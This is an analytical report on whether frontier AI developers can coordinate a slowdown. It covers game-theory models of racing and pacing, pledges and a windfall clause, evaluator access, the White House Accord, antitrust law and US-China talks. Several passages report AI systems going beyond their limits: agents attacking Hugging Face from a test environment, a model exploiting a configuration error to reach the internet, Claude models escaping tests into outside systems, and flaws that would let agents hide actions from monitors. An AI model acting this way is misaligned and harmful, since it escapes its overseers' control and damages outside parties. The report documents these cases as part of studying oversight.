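Developers may be able to hold back without a contract if each can see what the other is doing and respond at once. Fudenberg and Koh study this in their two-company game, where danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. Each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Speed costs nothing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster would end both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profits grow at rate α as it advances and shrink at rate β as its rival advances. Because α is larger than β, both gain if they advance together.

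This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the results. Suppose safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. A company that races adds 60 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and takes 50 points off its rival's. At half speed, each effect is half as large. The companies discount the future at 20% a year, and the hazard is the same however far they are ahead of safety research.

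If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5% and they face no danger. Racing together therefore adds five points of growth, which is worth the danger as long as the hazard is below 5% a year. In general, this lower limit on the hazard is (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing can't last below it, because a company that races can guarantee itself at least what it would get if both raced.

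Between 5% and 30% a year, both companies prefer pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of this middle region, with different numbers, in which one company starts slightly ahead and its best choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its initial profits. Slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.340 if the follower keeps racing, so that both then race, and 0.370 if the follower starts pacing.

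The upper limit, 30% in the invented example, is (1 − g)α. A company with a clear lead sets the level of danger alone. If it drops from full speed to half speed, it gives up 30 points of profit growth and removes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. When the hazard is above 30%, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival never will, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium, though pacing still is.

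In the pacing equilibrium, companies that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as the research does. If they are slightly ahead of the research, they pause until it catches up. If they are far ahead, they race, because the wait would be long and dangerous and they would lose too much growth. Companies that delay pacing for too long can therefore lose the option to pace.

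Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In the invented example, if safety research moved at three quarters of top speed, the two limits would fall from 5% to 2.5% and from 30% to 15%. A careful newcomer that published good safety methods might therefore help rivals to pace without signing anything, although Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given in their model.

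### When progress is hidden

The threat to respond works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. In an extension of the game, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new system stays hidden for a fixed time before the company deploys it. A company that secretly races during that time builds a lead that its rival can't easily close. The table shows the longest delay at which companies in the invented example can still sustain pacing, with each outcome valued in years of current profits.

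| Hazard per year while ahead of safety research | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium with full visibility | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.1 | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 6.3 | 6.7 | Either | 3 months |
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Either | 15 months |
| 20% | 3.3 | 6.7 | Either | 4.5 years |
| 40% | 2.0 | 6.7 | Pacing | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm when racing is only slightly worse than pacing. At a hazard of 6%, an evaluator who shortened the delay from six months to one would make pacing possible. At 4%, even perfect visibility would not help, because the companies would rather race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside a company, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

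The extension probably understates the problem with secrecy because it assumes that a system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, and a company can use a hidden model to speed up its own research.

This analysis covers only two companies, so it doesn't settle what effect a third would have. A company that cheated would have another rival to overtake, and the other two might each wait for the other to respond. But if all three raced, each would lose customers to two rivals instead of one, so racing together might look worse and pacing better. The third company could also be one that never stops. In the two-company game, a leader can slow down and hope that the follower will stop when it catches up, but with two followers it would have to trust both.

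### Pledges that bind only if others sign

A developer that fears being the only one to slow down can make a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if enough others sign. Suppose there are four developers, again with invented numbers. Each developer that paces loses 6 in profit but reduces the danger by an amount worth 4 to every developer, including itself. If all four race, each developer's payoff is 0.

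A developer that paces alone gets 4 − 6, or −2, so none does. If all four pace, each gets 16 − 6, or 10. If a pledge takes effect once three developers have signed, and two already have, a third gets 12 − 6, or 6, by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs. The fourth gets 10 if it signs but 12 if it stays out and benefits from the others' restraint, so the likely result is that three pace and one races.

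If the pledge needs all four signatures to take effect, no developer can stay out and still benefit. Each gets 10 if all four sign and 0 otherwise. Signing early is also safe, because a developer isn't bound until the others have signed. Economists call this kind of pledge an assurance contract.

Now a fifth developer enters near the front of the race. If it races, the added danger lowers every developer's payoff by 4, so each gets −4 if all five race. The outcome depends on what the newcomer does and on how many signatures the pledge needs.

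| The pledge takes effect once | The newcomer signs | The newcomer stays out and races |
|---|---|---|
| Four have signed | 10 each, but any developer can leave and get 12 | 6 for each of the four and 12 for the newcomer |
| All five have signed | 10 each, and a developer that leaves gets −4 | The pledge never takes effect, and everyone gets −4 |

The newcomer's refusal does far more damage when the pledge needs every developer to sign than when it needs only four. But if four are enough, the newcomer's signature may do little good. It lets an older member leave without ending the agreement, and four developers are then pacing, the same number as if the newcomer had refused and the older members had all stayed.

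The obvious repair is a pledge that ends if any signatory leaves but doesn't depend on developers who never signed. This would produce the better result in both columns if developers believed the pledge would really end. But if one of the five left, the other four would get 6 each by keeping the pledge and −4 each by going back to racing, so they would be tempted to keep it. A developer thinking of leaving can work this out, so the threat to end the agreement has to be made credible, perhaps with a contract that releases everybody automatically and would take months to replace.

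If the newcomer races, restraint is still worthwhile for the four as long as it costs each of them less than 16. The cost could reach that level if the newcomer took enough of their customers. The example assumes that each developer adds its own share of the danger. If one racing developer near the front instead brings back nearly all of the danger, as the N versus N+1 argument assumes, the four would give up profit for almost no reduction in danger and would have no reason to sign.

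### Promising to share the winnings

Developers could make a binding promise that reduces the value of winning, instead of one that limits their speed. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which developers would promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

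To that model's enmity, e, which is how much a developer minds a rival's success, Bova and colleagues add τ, the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and donation enmity, d, which is how much a developer minds the money going to those causes instead of to itself. Take an enmity of 0.5, a pledge of half the prize, and a donation enmity of 0.2:

1. Without the clause, winning is worth 1 to a developer and a rival's success is worth 0.5.
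2. With the clause, the winner keeps half the prize and values the donated half at 80% of its worth, so winning is worth 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9.
3. The rival's half of the prize is now worth 0.25 to the loser, but the donation is worth 0.4 to it, the same as to the winner. Losing is therefore worth 0.65.
4. The gap between winning and losing has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. As a fraction of the value of winning, it is now 0.28.

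The developers then race exactly as they would if their enmity were 0.28. The general formula for this effective enmity is

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The next table shows the chance of disaster when everybody's capability is public and skill matters relatively little (μ = 1 in the Armstrong model).

| Developers | No clause | Half the prize pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 25% |
| 3 | 53% | 34% |
| 4 | 61% | 42% |
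| 5 | 67% | 49% |

A newcomer still makes the race more dangerous in every row. But in this example, four developers with the clause are no more dangerous than two without it. Each developer also does better with the clause. With three developers, the expected payoff rises from 0.31 to 0.48, because a better chance of surviving is worth more than the money given away. Bova and colleagues find that developers have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous.

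They also find that developers rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. In the example, the leader gains from the clause unless its capability is more than 0.45 above the next developer's. A leader that far ahead is already taking most or all precautions, so the clause costs it money and adds little or no safety.

That result covers developers that are still racing, but the commitment is harder to enforce after one of them has won. A company that has won and is making enormous profits no longer needs its rivals to hold back, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If rivals expect the winner to keep the money, the clause gives them no reason to slow down.

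The clause also fails if developers don't care what the donations achieve. With a donation enmity of 1, the formula gives the original enmity, e, however much they pledge. The pledge reduces the value of winning and losing in the same proportion, so the incentive to race is unchanged. The clause works poorly if founders want power or a place in history, which are hard to donate.

A selfish developer might still respond if the promise to share winnings covered only the prize and not the rest of its business. In Gan's main scenario, shrinking the prize to a third of its size, with everything else the same, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But it also lowers P/B from 3 to 1, which is below the threshold of 3 for three developers. If one developer then made a small pledge to slow down, its rivals would speed up slightly, making the lone pledge less useful.

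To get developers to join, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor has signed. This protects a signatory from giving away its winnings while a rival keeps everything, but it also lets any newcomer block the clause by refusing to sign. If the others applied the clause without the newcomer, they would care less about losing to each other but just as much about losing to the newcomer.

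### What a newcomer would have to promise

A newcomer that commits to going very slowly, whatever anyone else does, is nearly harmless. It also has little influence, because it is so unlikely to win that its rivals race each other as before. It has more influence if it promises to go slowly as long as the others do. This promise helps most if few developers are near the front, if they can watch one another closely, and if the newcomer's joining completes an agreement instead of giving an older member a chance to leave. But a conditional promise influences the others because the newcomer will race if they refuse, so a careful newcomer founded to prevent a race would have to be willing to join one.

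An uncommitted newcomer can undo an agreement that needs its signature by refusing to sign, but the members can avoid this by not requiring the signature. It is harder to avoid the damage if the newcomer takes enough of their customers, or if one racing developer near the front brings back most of the danger. Both risks depend on how soon the newcomer catches up. Suppose the members advance at half speed while the newcomer races, and it needs 12 months at full speed to reach their present position. It closes half a month of the gap every month and catches up in two years. If the members slow to a quarter of full speed, it catches up in 16 months. A more cautious agreement therefore gives its members less time to bring the newcomer in.

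The newcomer doesn't have to slow down during those months. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the company behind races until it catches up. This adds no danger, because only the more advanced company can get ahead of safety research. The newcomer does have to promise not to pull ahead once it has caught up. By then its investors will have paid for years of catching up and the lead will be within reach, so any deposit or outside evaluator has to be in place beforehand.

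## What developers have pledged and whether rivals followed

Frontier developers made several promises about safety and speed in 2026, and their rivals' reactions are a rough test of the theory. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to let outsiders inspect it. No two developers have publicly announced a limit on their speed, although a lawsuit alleges that four of them agreed to slow down together.

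### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026 so that this commitment no longer applies when the company doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

The new condition follows from the first premise of the N versus N+1 argument, that a developer that pauses alone protects nobody if a close rival carries on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar point about AI development in general, writing that a developer that holds back may leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

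But a promise with this condition lapses when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut its safety effort. If a significant lead means six months, Anthropic would never have had to pause, because OpenAI's GPT-4 is the only model to have led Epoch AI's index for that long since March 2023. Anthropic's unreleased models may at times have put it further ahead than the index shows. Even so, if every developer adopted the same rule, it could require at most one of them to pause at any time.

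A newcomer can therefore release the leader from its promise by catching up, even if the newcomer takes every precaution. A commitment to pause if close rivals also paused would avoid this weakness, because it could still bind developers that were equally advanced.

The original promise wasn't very credible either, since Anthropic could rewrite it and did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a different promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise doesn't mention competitors, but only Anthropic's leaders can say whether that condition has been met.

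### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its AI systems got past their restrictions. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

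The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

Outsiders could check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

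No rival is known to have slowed down because OpenAI did. The pauses gave rivals little reason to, since OpenAI was repairing its security and hadn't made resuming training conditional on what others did. Other companies also had their own reasons to be careful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models had escaped from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and got into outside organisations' systems. If Anthropic became more cautious that summer, its own incidents explain this at least as well as OpenAI's example.

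The pauses show that a frontier developer can briefly stop some of its training without dropping out of the race. Together they lasted 25 days, about half the median time that a model stays in the lead, and OpenAI still released Astra in September. That is encouraging, but it is little guide to whether a company could go slowly for a year and stay in the race.

### A letter and a three-step plan

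In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the neolab Thinking Machines.

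The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, so people could sign it if they wanted the option of a slowdown but didn't think it was time for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. A substantial number of Meta employees signed, but xAI's staff were conspicuously missing.

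John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the letter would help establish common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate. Common knowledge can matter for a promise to slow down, because a developer that privately favours restraint may still race if it thinks its rivals don't share that view.

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter by calling for a slower pace now. Amodei had two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computers. He proposed three steps:

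1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

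Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. The other two steps require other people's agreement, and the number of developers should matter most for them.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported the essay the same day. Altman also promised that OpenAI would adopt the first step. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a finished model would not prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down.

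Supporting the essay therefore committed most of them to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. He also described how Anthropic gets rivals to copy its safety practices. When recruits say they joined because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A careful newcomer could plausibly influence its rivals this way, though this account comes from the company that benefits from it.

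Amodei admits that this influence works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could use the same influence from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. If so, a careful developer that stayed slightly behind might get most of the benefit while giving its rivals less reason to hurry.

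### Outside evaluators move in

Both companies have begun the first step, but on very different terms. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given METR access to its internal systems, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

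| | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Six researchers with offices and company laptops | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on short pilot projects |
| **What they examine** | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed topics, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| **What they can't see** | Customer data, legally privileged documents and, usually, model architecture | Slack messages and whatever else falls outside the agreed access |
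| **What they can publish** | Their own findings, without a company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | Varies: Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they fall well short of what Altman promised. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though such checks are the main reason for having an evaluator inside the company. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says he asked colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

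Balesni was one of three employees OpenAI fired in October. He and a second employee believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

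Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. METR is the only organisation in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator before METR arrived. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should not do other significant business with the developers they evaluate.

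Even so, two leading developers now have METR working inside them, so METR comes close to being the common inspector that would make a larger agreement easier to police. If it could tell each company whether the other was keeping to a limit, neither would have to reveal its secrets to its rival. METR can't do that at present because there is no limit to check. Clubic also reports that METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and that even METR researchers on other projects with the company can't see its work.

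This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer following another. Altman made his promise within hours, but OpenAI took two months to sign its first agreements, and they were narrower than the promise. OpenAI described them as a way to meet its commitments under a White House agreement and didn't mention Altman's promise. So Anthropic probably influenced the promise, but the government may have had more influence on the agreements OpenAI signed.

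### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised to adopt several layers of safety controls, including audits. But the accord is voluntary, and Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the signatories can develop AI.

None of the six signatories is Chinese, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not included. The French company Mistral and neolabs such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines didn't sign either. But all three frontier developers, by the strict count, did sign, and no newcomer's refusal prevented the deal. The signatories may all have been willing because the accord required so little. If it had included a limit on the pace of development, Meta might well have refused, given Zuckerberg's doubts.

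In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before by speeding up. But the accord could make AI safer if the audits led companies to put more effort into safety. The AI Futures Project's worked example, the source of Gan's 75% probability of catastrophe, includes a stronger arrangement in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's work and the government sets a maximum for that risk. This lowers the assumed probability of catastrophe to about 40%. The accord provides for outside auditors but sets no maximum risk.

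It is also unclear what would happen to a signatory that ignored the accord. An auditor's public criticism could embarrass it, but its rivals have not agreed on a response and lose nothing by staying in the accord. Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

### Whether competition law stands in the way

American competition law makes the second of Amodei's steps risky without the government's help. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a law firm, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown in either of two ways:

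- It could see the slowdown as a bare agreement to restrict output, like a cartel's production quota. Such agreements are automatically illegal, and a safety justification would probably not save one.
- It could see the slowdown as part of a legitimate collaboration. It would then weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

The wording and structure of an agreement can affect which legal test applies to it. Companies that promise to slow down together face much more legal risk than companies that fund safety research together but set their own schedules. An American law on cooperative research gives joint projects some protection, but only part of what a pacing agreement would need.

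Pacing requires limits on how fast companies move, and the safer kind of agreement doesn't set any. If companies share the cost of safety research but remain free to race, each still gains by getting ahead. Faster safety research would nonetheless help, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes pacing easier to sustain.

Enforcers have been sceptical of a special antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit such work.

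A 2014 policy statement gives companies some reassurance that they can share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could probably warn each other about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards on similar terms. But the statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or on when to release a model. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which would have been another source of advice. The next administration asked for comments on new guidelines but didn't replace the old ones, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

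On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs cite the July letter and the supportive replies to Amodei's essay, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. This is a problem for developers that want to build trust, because the public statements that show rivals they aren't alone in wanting restraint can also serve as evidence of a deal.

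The lawsuit may fail, since agreeing with an essay falls well short of accepting a limit, but it could make companies more cautious about discussing limits. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

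The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down voluntarily and may ask the government for regulation. That leaves a unilateral pledge, which rivals may ignore, or a law that applies to everyone. A law has an important advantage in the N versus N+1 argument because it doesn't need every developer's consent. A new developer could lobby against a limit on the pace of development, but it couldn't block one just by refusing to sign.

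Established companies can lobby too. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Ferguson's moat is a barrier that protects established companies from competitors. In a similar charge, quoted in The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*, Mistral says some incumbents are using the moment "to consolidate their market position" through rules designed to favour them. aicentral describes how this could happen unintentionally. If the leading companies help decide which tests a model must pass before release, they can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

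The charge is more convincing when a rule costs every developer the same amount. Suppose evaluators, secure buildings and paperwork cost each developer $200 million a year, an invented figure. That would be about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was roughly $10 billion in early 2026. The 29 neolabs in The Economist's count had raised an average of about $790 million each, and a year of these costs would use up about a quarter of that. The cost of OpenAI's monitoring, by contrast, grows with the amount of computing power a company monitors, so a small developer with similar overheads would pay proportionally less.

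A speed limit that applies only at the frontier would erode the leaders' advantage, because everyone behind them could keep racing until they caught up. But a limit on the computing power that any developer may use could keep the current leaders ahead. The charge that such rules protect the leaders therefore depends on whether they restrain the companies in front or make it harder for others to catch up.

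Critics who call pacing a moat and people who oppose new frontier developers may both expect some of these rules to reduce the number of newcomers who reach the frontier. The critics think this would leave a few companies with too much power, while supporters of the N versus N+1 argument think it would make the race easier to control. Concentration of power is also Forethought's main objection to a single project. Showing that a rule keeps newcomers out doesn't settle which side is right, but it is a good reason not to let incumbents write the rule.

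Self-interest also doesn't explain all support for pacing. Schulman works for a neolab that would have to catch up under any new rules, yet he signed the July letter and said he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

### What came of the talks with China

Governments made less progress on the third step than companies made on the first. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

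The channel could help stop an incident from turning into a larger crisis. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't specify when it would start operating, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. It isn't clear whether the November meeting took place. Neither government has announced a limit on the pace of development.

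Trump ruled out a pause for the United States as his summit with Xi Jinping ended, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed that it was at least a year ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A few weeks earlier, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

Chinese state media had their own reasons for suspicion, because Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development while restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would help preserve the American lead. *China Daily* compared his plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A country that is behind has little reason to join an agreement meant to keep it there unless it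 gets something in return, as the countries that gave up nuclear weapons did.

How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A one-year delay would more than use up the average American lead of seven months, unless chip restrictions lengthened the lead or China slowed down too. A two-year delay would probably be too long even by Trump's higher estimate of the lead.

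*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.
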